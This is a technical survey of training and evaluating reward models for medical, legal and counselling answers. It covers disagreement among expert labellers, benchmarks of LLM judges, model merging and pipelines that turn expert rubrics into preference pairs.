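In these labels, all three physicians chose the same answer on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the other 44.8%. No model could match individual physicians' choices more than 85% of the time, because even the majority's answer on a split pair matches only two of the three. Two of the physicians, picked at random, agree on 70% of pairs (0.552 + 0.448 × 1/3). A reward model that matched individual physicians 78% of the time would therefore predict a physician's choice better than a colleague's choice does.

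Even 85% is too high for physicians outside the panel, because the majority includes the vote of the physician the model is tested against. If the whole profession were evenly divided on each pair in a set, the majority of any three votes would still agree with a random one of the three 75% of the time. But no model could predict a fourth physician's vote more than 50% of the time.

Lyu and colleagues' figures are compatible with a ceiling of anywhere from 70% to 82% on how accurately a model can predict a new physician's choices. The ceiling would be 82% if physicians split about 82 to 18 on every pair, and 70% if they split evenly on about 60% of pairs and all agreed on the rest. Three votes per pair are too few to distinguish between these possibilities. A model tested against the majority labels, however, could score 100%, so an accuracy figure means little unless the researchers say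 which labels they used.

### Training on a split vote

Suppose an employee has an offer from a competitor, but her contract bars her from joining one for a year. One answer is that she should accept, because the clause is probably too broad to enforce and she can defend against a claim. Another is that she should negotiate a release before she starts. Both could be sound legal advice. Accepting suits a client who has savings and an offer that is about to expire, while negotiating suits a client who could not afford a lawsuit. Suppose three lawyers compare the answers without knowing her circumstances, and two of them prefer negotiating.

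Majority vote labels this pair a win for negotiating, just as if all three experts had agreed. Let g be the score for negotiating minus the score for accepting. The Bradley-Terry loss is −log sigmoid(g), which is 0.41 at g = 0.69 and 0.05 at g = 3. The loss keeps falling as g grows, so this pair pushes g up until training ends or other pairs counteract it.

A soft label uses the share of votes as the target:

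loss = −(2/3) × log sigmoid(g) − (1/3) × log(1 − sigmoid(g)).

The slope of this loss is sigmoid(g) − 2/3, so the loss is lowest where sigmoid(g) = 2/3, which gives a gap of g = ln((2/3) / (1/3)) = ln 2, or 0.69. The loss then rises from 0.64 at that gap to 1.05 at a gap of 3. For unanimous pairs, the loss keeps falling however large the gap gets, so a panel of three can make the reward model overconfident even with soft labels.

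How much the smaller gap affects the policy depends on the training method. Best-of-n selection takes the higher-scoring answer however small the gap, so between these two answers it would always choose the advice to negotiate. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(g/β), where g is the gap and β is the strength of the penalty. With equal starting odds, a gap of 0.69 gives odds of two to one when β is 1, the same as the lawyers' vote, and 1,024 to one when β is 0.1. Standard GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the gap has no effect in a group with only these two scores.

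A gap of 0.69 can also mean either that two answers are nearly equal in quality or that they offer very different advice on which lawyers are firmly divided. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer an average score and a variance to separate these cases. Preference pairs alone can't determine both, because doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The researchers therefore added rough labels for whether each answer met a low and a high standard. Developers can then use a cautious score, such as the 10th percentile. An answer with an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 would score 0.72, while one with an average of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would score 1.54. In the researchers' tests, cautious scores of this kind selected better answers.

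Fang and colleagues compared majority and soft labels on general-purpose data and found no consistent difference in accuracy. Majority labels tended to produce less realistic probabilities, and a policy trained against the resulting reward soon got worse, while one trained using soft labels held up better. Another reward model, rather than people, judged the final answers.

Soft labels don't necessarily help a reward model recognise new disputes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested Bradley-Terry models trained on every individual vote, which in principle has the same optimal gap between two responses' scores as training on soft labels. On new pairs, the size of that gap was slightly worse than chance at separating disputed pairs from agreed ones. Models that predicted an average and a variance did modestly better, reaching 0.58 and 0.62 on the two datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is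 perfect.

Small panels limit every method. If 80% of physicians prefer one of two answers, a random panel of three is unanimous 52% of the time and favors the other answer by majority 10% of the time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) found in *Same Target, Different Basins*, an experiment on images, that when each item had only a few votes, training on the votes one at a time worked better than training on their average. Whether this is also true of expert preferences is unknown.

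Dropping disputed pairs avoids having to choose a training target for them, but would discard 44.8% of Lyu and colleagues' data. It removes difficult questions along with mistakes, so the reward model gets no direct training on the questions that divide professionals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that labels with less agreement were still useful for training on engaging chat replies, but cautions that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

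Weighting raters keeps all the pairs but gives some people's votes more influence. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability during training. On general-purpose data labeled by 227 annotators, a Llama 3 model trained this way had a 41.1% win rate on an automated test, compared with 36.7% for ordinary DPO. However, a competent expert from a minority school of thought can look unreliable and lose influence, as could happen to the stricter psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study. The skill weights that Singh and colleagues propose for clinicians carry the same risk.

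Developers can also train a separate model, or a separate output of one model, for each expert or school. This preserves minority views, but it requires a record of who gave each label, and each output learns from fewer labels. The benefit may be small. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, found that modelling annotators individually or using soft labels had more effect on which comments' labels the predictions matched than on how closely they matched overall. Someone must also decide which output to use for each user. Modelling each lawyer separately would not suit the employee's case, because the right answer for her depends on whether she can afford a lawsuit.

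### Tests on expert labels

No study appears to have compared these methods by training reward models on the same medical or legal preference pairs. The closest evidence comes from classifiers, which assign cases to categories.

For *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues had 11 intensive care consultants rate the severity of the same 60 cases from A to E. They trained a model on each consultant's labels, then tested the models on 2,600 records from another hospital's patients, who had either left intensive care alive or died there within the hour. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. The score was 0.438 when the vote included only the consultants whose labels were easiest for a model to learn.

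The test suggests that filtering out inconsistent raters can help, but it may have exaggerated the benefit. It counted only a rating of A as correct for patients who left alive and only E for those who died, which favored consultants who readily used the ends of the scale. A consultant's labels can also be easy to learn because the consultant applied a crude rule.

Wong, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies*, found a clearer benefit from pooling the experts' labels. Five experts labelled deposits of the protein amyloid in 20,099 images of brain tissue. Models trained on the experts' consensus mostly outperformed those trained on one expert's labels, even on tests the researchers expected to favour the individual models. The researchers also varied how many experts had to mark a deposit before it counted. A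 low threshold misses fewer deposits but gives more false alarms. A medical reward could use a low threshold for safety, marking an answer as dangerous if even one physician objects.

In law, *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S, et al., 2024) trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, using the judges' votes as soft labels. Compared with training on majority labels, this barely changed the average distance between the model's probabilities and the votes on split decisions, which went from 41.0 to 40.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. The F1 score for predicting the outcome of those decisions fell from 53.7 to 46.2, also out of 100. The test included only 112 split decisions, and about 93% of the votes in the full dataset were unanimous, so soft and majority labels were identical for most of the training data.

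For a model that predicts a court's ruling, the judges' majority vote is the natural target because it decides the case. A majority vote among lawyers on what to advise has no such authority, and a client may need to hear the minority's argument.

### Error to reduce or information to keep

Sylolypavan and colleagues treat much disagreement as noise, meaning unwanted variation in judgements that should be identical. A patient's treatment should not depend on which doctor is on duty, and a reward model that learns each doctor's lapses will pass them on to the model it is used to train. The fact that the pathologists contradicted their own diagnoses supports this view, as does the success of consensus labels for brain tissue. The remedies are to describe cases more fully, collect more votes, and have the experts discuss cases until they agree.

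*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues instead that where experts persistently disagree, the distribution of their votes is a better training target than any single label. Jafari and colleagues add that an average of incompatible standards may match no psychiatrist's judgement. They also doubt that discussion would help, because it would require someone to abandon a defensible approach and might produce conformity rather than a better answer. They propose that experts declare their approach before labelling, so developers can choose whose labels suit a particular use, such as a crisis line.

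There is a strong case for preserving disagreement about values, such as how explicitly an AI system should state its limits, but a weak one for preserving disagreement about facts. If a third of physicians approve a dangerous dose, a reward model should not give it a third of the probability on that basis. Jafari and colleagues had only three raters and never asked them to rate the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement they attribute to principle may be the raters' own inconsistency.

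Developers can test which kind of disagreement they have. They can show an expert the same pair again weeks later, add missing facts to see whether the votes converge, and check whether an expert's declared approach predicts the vote. If the three lawyers had known that the employee had no savings, they might all have told her to negotiate. In that case, the developer should add the missing fact to the question rather than use a soft label. These tests require a record of each expert's vote, identity and reasons, which developers cannot recover from a majority label.

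## How well general-purpose reward models judge medical and legal answers

Expert labels are expensive and often contradict one another, so developers have good reason to try an existing reward model first. In law, the best general-purpose LLM judges pick the better of two answers more than 80% of the time, at least when one is clearly better. Small reward models fine-tuned on general preferences do less well. There is less evidence in medicine, and most of it concerns old models.

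### Chinese legal questions

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 1,331 preference pairs about Chinese law. The pairs cover 41 kinds of task at five levels: knowledge (e.g. reciting a statute), understanding (e.g. summarising a judgment), analysis (e.g. weighing evidence), decision (e.g. predicting a sentence) and writing (e.g. drafting an indictment).

About 30 models supplied the answers. Annotators with legal training used a reference answer to write a rubric for each question. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then scored most answers from 0 to 100 against the rubrics, but the researchers used fixed rules to score recited statutes and predicted sentences. They paired answers only if the better one scored at least 10% higher and ranked in the top half. Five master's students in law spent 560 hours checking the pairs, and the researchers kept those where the student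 agreed with the automatic score.

One question is about a company that has not paid a 70,000-yuan fine. Under both answers, the authority should send a written demand, add a daily surcharge and then apply to a court. In the preferred answer, the surcharge is 3% a day, capped at the amount of the fine. The rejected answer is neatly numbered, but in it the surcharge is only "a specified proportion".

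Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 86.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 85.0% and GPT-5.5 with 83.7%. Their developers have since released newer models. The best fine-tuned reward model, Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM, scored 78.3%, and the best scalar reward model scored 78.1%. Huang and colleagues conclude that general preferences hardly transfer to law. However, the fine-tuned models all have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the leaders are probably far larger, so it is fairer to compare each fine-tuned model with the model it was fine-tuned from.

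| Starting model | Accuracy when prompted as a judge | Accuracy of reward models fine-tuned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 78.1%, 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.8% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.4% | 67.0%, 68.9%, 70.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 56.2% | 71.4% |

Fine-tuning made the model a better judge of legal answers in six of these seven cases. General preference training therefore carries over to law to some extent, but not enough to make up for a small model's other weaknesses. A frontier model is the better judge for developers who can afford one, but those who need a small, fast reward model will probably still gain from general fine-tuning.

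Legal training gave no clear advantage. LegalOne-8B, a language model trained for law, scored 74.7% overall, slightly less than the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. It was 7 points ahead on knowledge tasks, at 83.5%, but scored only 54.8% on writing tasks, close to chance, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.6%. This suggests that legal knowledge alone is not enough to judge legal writing.

Understanding and writing were the hardest levels for most models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 81.4% on understanding and 82.7% on writing, compared with 91.8% on knowledge. Length may be part of the difficulty, since the writing questions were on average 27 times as long as the knowledge questions.

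Giving the judge a reference answer helped more than any other method tested. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 77.8% to 86.1%, almost level with Claude Opus 4.7 without one, and raised Claude Opus 4.7 itself to 91.8%. The effect was mixed on writing tasks, where Kimi K2.5 fell from 71.8% to 66.5%, perhaps because a good pleading need not resemble the reference. The overall gain may also be larger than a developer would see elsewhere, because the annotators wrote their rubrics from the same reference answers, which therefore contain information about what the labels rewarded. Asking judges to write their own rubrics first did not reliably help, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's overall accuracy from 80.7% to 71.8%.

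Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on about 39,000 legal pairs, mostly from judicial exams. GPT-5.2 scored six answers to each question against a reference answer, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. After this training, a scalar reward model built on Qwen3-8B reached 73.0%, worse than simply prompting Qwen3-8B (75.7%) or using the scalar model that other developers had fine-tuned from it on general preferences (78.1%). Training Qwen3-8B as a judge, with GRPO and a reward for correct verdicts, brought it to 79.0%. The older Qwen2.5-7B started at 65.8% and gained more, reaching 72.6% as a scalar model and 70.8% as a judge. Training on many legal pairs therefore does not guarantee a better legal reward model, at least when a language model supplies the labels.

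### Whether the legal scores are too high

The way the researchers selected pairs probably makes all judges, especially LLM judges, look more accurate than they are. Requiring a clear score gap removes close calls. Requiring a student to agree with the automatic score removes the pairs on which Gemini and a person with legal training disagreed, and other LLM judges may well make the same mistakes as Gemini on those pairs.

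In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with one another about 80% of the time, and with the automatic scores about as often. As a rough calculation, suppose that students had rejected the automatic choice on 20 of every 100 candidate pairs. A judge that is right on 87% of the other 80 gets about 70 of them right. If it chose the same answer as the students on half of the rejected pairs, its accuracy on all 100 would be 80%. If it chose the same answer as Gemini on three quarters of them, its accuracy would be 75%.

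Answer length may also have raised scores. The preferred answers were a third longer on average, and nearly twice as long in decision tasks, so a judge that favors long answers would score higher, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* seem to have done. On writing tasks, the students could read Gemini's reasoning before they decided. They agreed with one another 96% of the time on these tasks, compared with 65% on analysis tasks, which may reflect Gemini's influence more than how clearly one answer was better.

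There is less evidence that the labels favor a particular model. If they mainly reflected Gemini's preferences, Gemini models should have ranked highest, but the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, came fourth. The judges checked for self-preference also chose their own answers less often than the labels did. The labels have also had some human checking, whereas LLM judges alone produced the labels for LRB, a similarly named Oxford benchmark from *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026).

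The ranking did predict which reward models were useful for best-of-n selection. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 100 questions from two other legal tests, and ten reward models chose among them. Their benchmark ranking correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with the quality of the answers they chose. But the gains were small. Claude Opus 4.5 raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3, and the weakest reward model left it at 50.9. A reward model that ranks high on a benchmark and selects good answers may still be the wrong one to train with. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a trained policy can turn out much worse if its reward model comes from a different model family.

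### Medical images

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,026 questions about medical images, including scans and tissue slides, from 13 parts of the body. The researchers selected questions that fewer than three of five small models could answer, and clinicians reviewed them. Twelve models wrote answers, and the researchers picked two answers at random for each question. Three general practitioners chose the better answer overall and on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and comprehensiveness.

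Of the 32 models tested, OpenAI's o1 matched the practitioners' choices most often, at 68.9%. Medical training again gave no clear advantage. Five medical models scored between 51.3% and 57.8%, while the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is no larger than any of them, scored 65.0%. When asked only which answer was more accurate, a typical model was right about 55% of the time. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on a larger model's answers to 10,000 other difficult questions raised its overall agreement from 52.2% to 57.5%.

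By department, o1 did best in gastroenterology (76.0%) and worst in ear, nose and throat medicine (58.5%). The second figure appears to come from only 41 cases, so its standard error is about 8 points. No model reached 70% in eye medicine.

These scores do not show that medicine is harder to judge than law. The medical benchmark paired answers at random, so the two answers in a pair may be equally good or equally bad, whereas the legal benchmark excluded such pairs. The medical labels are also less reliable than they look. Ding and colleagues report that at least two of the three practitioners always agreed, but this is inevitable when three people each choose one of two answers. General practitioners also may not be the best judges of answers about tissue slides.

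Newer models have also replaced the leading ones, o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it measures how well they answer patients, not how well they judge answers. A more recent test of judging, *MedPRMBench* (2026), measures how well models find errors in individual steps of medical reasoning. In one category, a reward model trained for this task was 55.1% accurate, while three medical language models prompted to do it scored 57.6% to 59.0%.

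### Long courses of counselling

In counselling, a reply that sounds kind may still be wrong given what the client said weeks earlier. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2026) tests reward models on 118 courses of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy. Each course has six sessions, drawn from textbooks, published cases or simulated dialogues. Each reward model receives a summary of the treatment so far and the latest exchanges, then compares possible replies. The reply labelled as better is always the original counsellor's. Language models wrote the others, each with a subtle fault drawn from 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients report, such as feeling judged. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 pairs and chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

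The benchmark has 6,948 pairs and 6,945 sets in which the original is compared with four faulty replies. The best model overall was a scalar reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, which chose the original in 86.5% of pairs and 67.0% of sets. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, prompted as a judge, chose it in 78.0% of pairs and 73.4% of sets. Some drop from pairs to sets is unavoidable because the original has to beat more replies, but Zhou and colleagues take the general drop as a sign that pairwise accuracy overstates a reward model's ability. If the Llama model's errors were independent, it would choose the original in only 56% of sets (0.865^4), so its 67.0% is better than its pairwise accuracy alone would predict.

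This ranking is weak evidence for choosing a scalar model over an LLM judge. The test included no frontier judges, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the strongest judges tested, has long been superseded. The top-ranked scalar model scored only 68.9% on the legal benchmark. Language models wrote all the faulty replies, but many of the originals came from other sources, so a reward model could also score well partly by recognising a style.

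The leading models scored lowest, about 65%, on replies that set goals, planned the session or reviewed the client's week. They were better at detecting a counsellor's rudeness or inattention than harm that builds up slowly. In sets of five, even the best models often scored below 65% when the faulty replies risked making the client's problems worse or reducing the client's hope. A developer would most want a reward model to detect these faults reliably, because a user may not notice them either.

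As in law, extra information helped. Giving GPT-4o-mini relevant CBT material raised its accuracy on sets from 62.7% to 65.8%, but asking it to reason step by step lowered accuracy to 57.8%.

### Why accuracy falls on unfamiliar preferences

A reward model learns what particular raters preferred among particular kinds of answer. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the raters and answers change. They took three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on the others in the same group. They focused mainly on training with labels from a weaker model, but the clearest evidence here comes from the models they trained on the original labels.

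One such reward model, trained on a dataset of human preferences called HelpSteer3, scored 79.3% on new pairs from that dataset and 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A model trained on the Anthropic data scored 72.6% on the same test. Of the 18.3-point drop, 6.7 points arose because the Anthropic preferences are harder to predict even with matching training data, and 11.6 because the training data did not match. Across all combinations of training and test data, a mismatch lowered the score by an average of 5.2 points.

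The datasets differ in several ways. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in the Anthropic data. People labelled some datasets and GPT-4 labelled another. The preferred answer is the longer one in 56% to 59% of the helpfulness pairs but in only 34% to 43% of the harmlessness pairs, so a model that favours longer answers would do better on the helpfulness pairs and worse on the harmlessness pairs. The experiments can't separate the effects of these differences. Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning also shifts a model's internal representations towards quirks of the training data. For models trained on weak labels, penalising that shift reduced the average shortfall on unfamiliar datasets only from 6.4 to 5.5 points.

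None of the six datasets is medical or legal, so the size of the loss in those fields could be quite different. On the legal benchmark, a reference answer brought Qwen3-14B within a point of Claude Opus 4.7, so missing knowledge probably explains much of the gap between them. But LegalOne-8B had the knowledge and still could not judge pleadings, which suggests that a reward model has to learn a profession's standards separately.

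### Merging models to add knowledge

One way to give a reward model knowledge without collecting expert preferences is to average its parameters with those of a model trained in the field. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, did this for mathematics and programming. Both models must descend from the same pretrained model, so that their parameters correspond. For each parameter in the main layers,

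merged value = λ × domain model's value + (1 − λ) × reward model's value.

The merged model keeps the reward model's scoring layer. With λ at 0.35, the value used in the main tests, a parameter of 1.0 in the domain model and 0.6 in the reward model becomes 0.74. The method needs no training on new preference pairs, only a small labelled set for choosing λ. Values between 0.2 and 0.5 worked best, and accuracy fell when λ was large.

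Merging a Llama 2 reward model with a mathematics model raised its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs from 68.2% to 85.2%, but its accuracy on difficult chat pairs fell from 47.6% to 44.7%. The gain was smaller in a practical test, choosing among 16 answers to school mathematics problems, where the share of correct choices rose from 35.3% to 40.5%. With a Mistral reward model, the benchmark score rose from 55.0% to 85.0%, but the share of correct choices rose only from 44.2% to 46.6%.

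The researchers did not test merging in medicine or law, where it may work less well. A model that can solve a mathematics problem can usually recognise a wrong solution, but LegalOne-8B's results on writing suggest that legal knowledge helps less with judging answers.

Later work has extended this idea. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) combines a text reward model with a model that reads images, which might one day suit medical scans. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains separate judges for mathematics, programming and safety, then trains a single model to reproduce their judgements. On ordinary chat, which none of the separate judges had been trained on, the combined judge scored 61.0%, compared with 59.4% before training and 58.1% for a judge trained on all three fields together. Within law, *LexReward* (2026) uses separate reward models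 for style, legal content and reasoning.

*JudgePanel* (2026) still uses expert labels but tries to reduce how many are needed. It starts with a general judge and 200 to 500 human-labelled examples from the new field. Simulated panel discussions expand each label into a written argument. The developer then fine-tunes a small set of added parameters on the results, so the judge keeps most of its general ability. At the $16 a judgement estimated for lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, 500 labels would cost about $8,000.

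## Training a reward model on medical, legal and counselling comparisons

In most of the systems described here, professionals write down what makes a good answer, and fixed rules or a language model apply that standard to thousands of answers. The scores are then turned into preference pairs to train a reward model. This costs less than having professionals label every pair, but the reward model learns their standard only as faithfully as the rules or the language model applied it.

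### From legal criteria to a reward model

*LexReward* covers the whole process for Chinese law. Legal experts listed what a good answer requires, then compared language models' answers with reference answers to find requirements they had missed. They settled on three dimensions:

- Style: how closely the answer reads like a court document.
- Element: whether it has the right parties, facts, statutes and decision.
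- Chain: whether the reasoning is complete, correct, in a logical order and free of repetition.

The researchers then had to score answers on each dimension. For style, they took statistics from 1,000 real judgments and wrote rules that measure how far an answer departs from them in its legal terms, emotive words, conjunctions, sentence lengths and stock phrases. Sentences in the judgments average 64.7 Chinese characters, with a standard deviation of 45.3. If an answer's sentences average 40 characters with a standard deviation of 20, its distance from the judgments is

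√((64.7 − 40)² + (45.3 − 20)²) = 35.4.

Dividing this distance by 26.1, the average for real judgments, gives a departure of 1.36. An answer with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 40 has a departure of 0.27. The style score is the negative of the average of the five departures, and it doesn't depend on whether anything in the answer is true.

The element score is the average of four scores between 0 and 1, which an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gives for the answer's parties, facts, statutes and decision. Its instructions are to give a very low statute score if the answer only refers to "relevant law", and a high one if it gives the law's name, the article number and what the article says. If two answers get 0.1 and 0.9 for statutes and 0.8 for everything else, their element scores are 0.625 and 0.825. The judge has no reference answer, so it may reward a precise citation of the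 wrong article. For the chain score, rules check the reasoning if the task prescribes its steps, and the LLM judge checks it otherwise.

To make preference pairs, the researchers had five small language models answer each question. If the answers scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, one type of pair would compare the best answer with the next best (0.9 and 0.8), another would compare a high score with a medium one (0.9 and 0.6), and a third would compare a medium score with a much lower one (0.6 and 0.2). The first type teaches fine distinctions between good answers, and the others teach broader ones. The researchers dropped any question on which all five answers tied. For element, 2,736 questions produced 2,244 pairs.

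The researchers used these pairs to train scalar reward models called LexRM, one for each dimension, starting from Qwen3-8B and using the Bradley-Terry loss. A developer could use the rubric scores directly as the reward, but rubrics often give the same score to answers of different quality. A scalar model can separate such answers, and it needs no LLM judge once trained.

Finally, the researchers merged the three models into one by adding up what each had learned. For each parameter,

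merged value = starting value + style change + element change + chain change.

If a parameter starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.52, 0.49 and 0.51 in the three models, its merged value is 0.50 + 0.02 − 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. Adding the changes keeps each one at full strength, unlike the averaging in DogeRM. The three sets of changes were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.03, suggesting that they might not interfere with one another.

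### How well the legal reward models worked

The style test measured how often each reward model picked the reference text over a model-written one in 1,000 pairs. In the other two tests, each reward model chose one answer to each question from those written by five models, and the researchers scored the chosen answers. Skywork is a general-purpose scalar reward model, and the version tested here also starts from Qwen3-8B.

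| Method | Style (% of pairs correct) | Element (score of chosen answers) | Chain (score of chosen answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Rubric score | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| LexRM for that dimension | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
| Merged LexRM | 69.8 | 65.8 | 46.8 |
| Skywork | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |

The trained reward model did better on every dimension than the rubric that labelled its training pairs. The researchers attribute this to the reward model's finer scores. But Skywork also beat the rubric on two dimensions without training on any of the legal pairs, so some of the improvement may come simply from using a capable scalar model.

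Skywork led on element because it more often picked the better answer to questions that asked for the length of a prison sentence (49.8 against 44.7) or the analysis of a case (64.2 against 59.2). LexRM was slightly better on statutes. Its lead on chain was only 0.3 points, so style was the only dimension on which it clearly beat Skywork. LexRM used far less training data, though, which matters to a developer who has no good general reward model to start from. A version of Skywork that starts from Llama 3.1 8B scored only 52.5% on style and 57.6% on element, so a general reward model is not always a safe substitute.

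Merging lowered style accuracy by 12 points, leaving it below the original rubric's. On chain, it removed nearly three quarters of the improvement over random choice, while on element it lowered accuracy by only half a point. Parameter changes can evidently interfere with one another's scores even when they point in unrelated directions. Running three separate models costs more, but it keeps the accuracy and lets a lawyer see which dimension an answer failed on.

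The researchers also trained policies with the separate reward models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 top-scoring answers for each dimension, then trained it with GRPO on another 1,000 questions. On element, the score rose from 57.8 to 60.6 after fine-tuning and to 66.7 after GRPO. A simpler reward that checked only the final answer reached 60.9. The element result is the most convincing of the policy results because its questions have known answers that LexRM never saw. On chain, GRPO with LexRM scored only 0.4 points higher than fine-tuning. The researchers did not train a policy with Skywork, so it is unclear which reward model would produce the better legal assistant.

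The legal experts contributed the criteria, while rules and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced the labels. In Huang and colleagues' training pairs, the professional input came from reference answers instead.

### A counselling dataset with 200 expert checks

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, followed a similar plan for counselling. Experts in social work and psychiatry wrote seven principles for a good reply to a client. Four are fairly general: empathy, relevance, clarity and safety. The other three, which come from counselling theory, are that a reply should help clients explore their own thoughts, support their autonomy, and suit how ready they are to change.

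The researchers collected 26,483 messages from people describing their problems. For each message, four models from a pool of 20 wrote replies, and GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle. Two replies formed a training pair if their average scores differed by at least one point. The resulting dataset, PsyCoPref, has 34,329 training pairs and 2,324 test pairs.

Two professional therapists then labelled 200 of the pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's label on 184 and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. They agreed with each other on 174, or 87%. These counts imply that both therapists rejected GPT-4o's label on 10 pairs, so about 5% of the labels look plainly wrong. The agreement is high partly because the researchers had left out pairs with similar scores.

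Each therapist received $1,500, or about $60 an hour, for this work and for later checks of the trained policy. Having them label every training pair once, at the 1.9 minutes per comparison that lawyers took in *JudgmentBench*, would have cost about $65,000.

A scalar reward model trained on PsyCoPref, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, matched 97.8% of the test labels. The best general model, Llama 3.1 70B prompted as a judge, matched 88.2%. GPT-4o wrote the labels, so these scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with therapists. If therapists would agree with 88.5% of the test labels too, the trained model would agree with therapists between 86.3% and 90.7% of the time. The general model would agree with them between 76.7% and 99.7% of the time, depending on how many of the same labels it and the therapists reject. These ranges overlap, so the test can't show which model is closer to therapists'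 judgement.

Developers who train on domain pairs should include general ones too. A model trained on 10,000 pairs, all from PsyCoPref, scored 96.3% on counselling but 74.5% on the general test RewardBench. Replacing half of the pairs with general ones lowered the counselling score by half a point and raised the RewardBench score to 89.6%, slightly higher than that of a model trained only on general pairs.

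The reward model also produced a better counselling policy, at least by GPT-4o's judgement. Over several rounds, Llama 3.1 8B wrote eight replies to each message, and the researchers used DPO to train it on the replies with the highest and lowest rewards. GPT-4o preferred the final policy's replies to GPT-4o's own 87% of the time, or 77% when the researchers asked for replies of similar length. The therapists agreed with GPT-4o in 82.5% of the comparisons they checked and also preferred the trained policy overall. Each reply answers a single message, so the results are limited evidence about a course of therapy.

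### Getting more from each medical label

In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) tried to get more training data from each labelled pair. They used 3,000 medical pairs from iCliniq, an online consultation service, to train an LLM judge from Llama 3 8B. The judge compared the two answers in a pair several times without seeing the label, explaining its reasoning each time. If two of five verdicts were right, matching each right verdict with each wrong one gave six pairs of judgements for DPO. A medical pair gave none if the verdicts were all right or all wrong.

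Some judgements counted for more than others. The researchers measured the judge's confidence by how predictable it found its own explanation. Each pair of judgements then received the weight

weight = log(1 + e^(α × gap)),

where the gap is 4 if both judgements were confident, 3 if one was, and 2 if neither was. With α set to 1, the weights are 4.02, 3.05 and 2.13. A confident mistake therefore gets a stronger correction than a hesitant one. But the added judgements contain no new medical opinion, and if the original label is wrong, all six pairs teach the same error.

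The trained judge picked the accepted medical answer 83% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4o and 68% for a scalar model trained on the same 3,000 pairs. With 500 pairs set aside for validation, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the lead over GPT-4o could easily be chance. The lead over the scalar model is too large to be chance, but that model may have been a weak baseline. Another scalar model, trained on 3,000 general pairs, scored below 50% on two general tests, which suggests something went wrong in its training.

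The reasoning here comes from the judge's own explanations, and all of the medical signal comes from the labels. Zhao and colleagues describe how they filtered and formatted the pairs but don't say who decided which answers to accept, so it is unclear how much of that signal came from doctors.

Alibaba's medical model QuarkMed uses human labels more selectively. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report*, describe a loop for its honesty reward, which is meant to measure medical accuracy:

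1. People correct a set of example judgements with reasoning and scores, which train an LLM judge.
2. The judge scores several answers to each question, and the researchers turn the scores into preference pairs.
3. These pairs and some manually labelled ones train a scalar reward model.
4. The scalar model scores new answers, and annotators relabel the cases where its scores are wrong or unclear. Both models then train on the corrected data.

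In this loop, people label the pairs of answers that the reward model is least certain how to rank. If two answers' scores differ by 0.1, the Bradley-Terry probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred is 52%, and a human label is very informative. If they differ by 3, the probability is 95%, and a label will usually confirm the ranking. Selecting pairs by uncertainty alone would never flag one that the model ranks confidently but wrongly, so developers would also need to have people check a random sample of the confidently ranked pairs.

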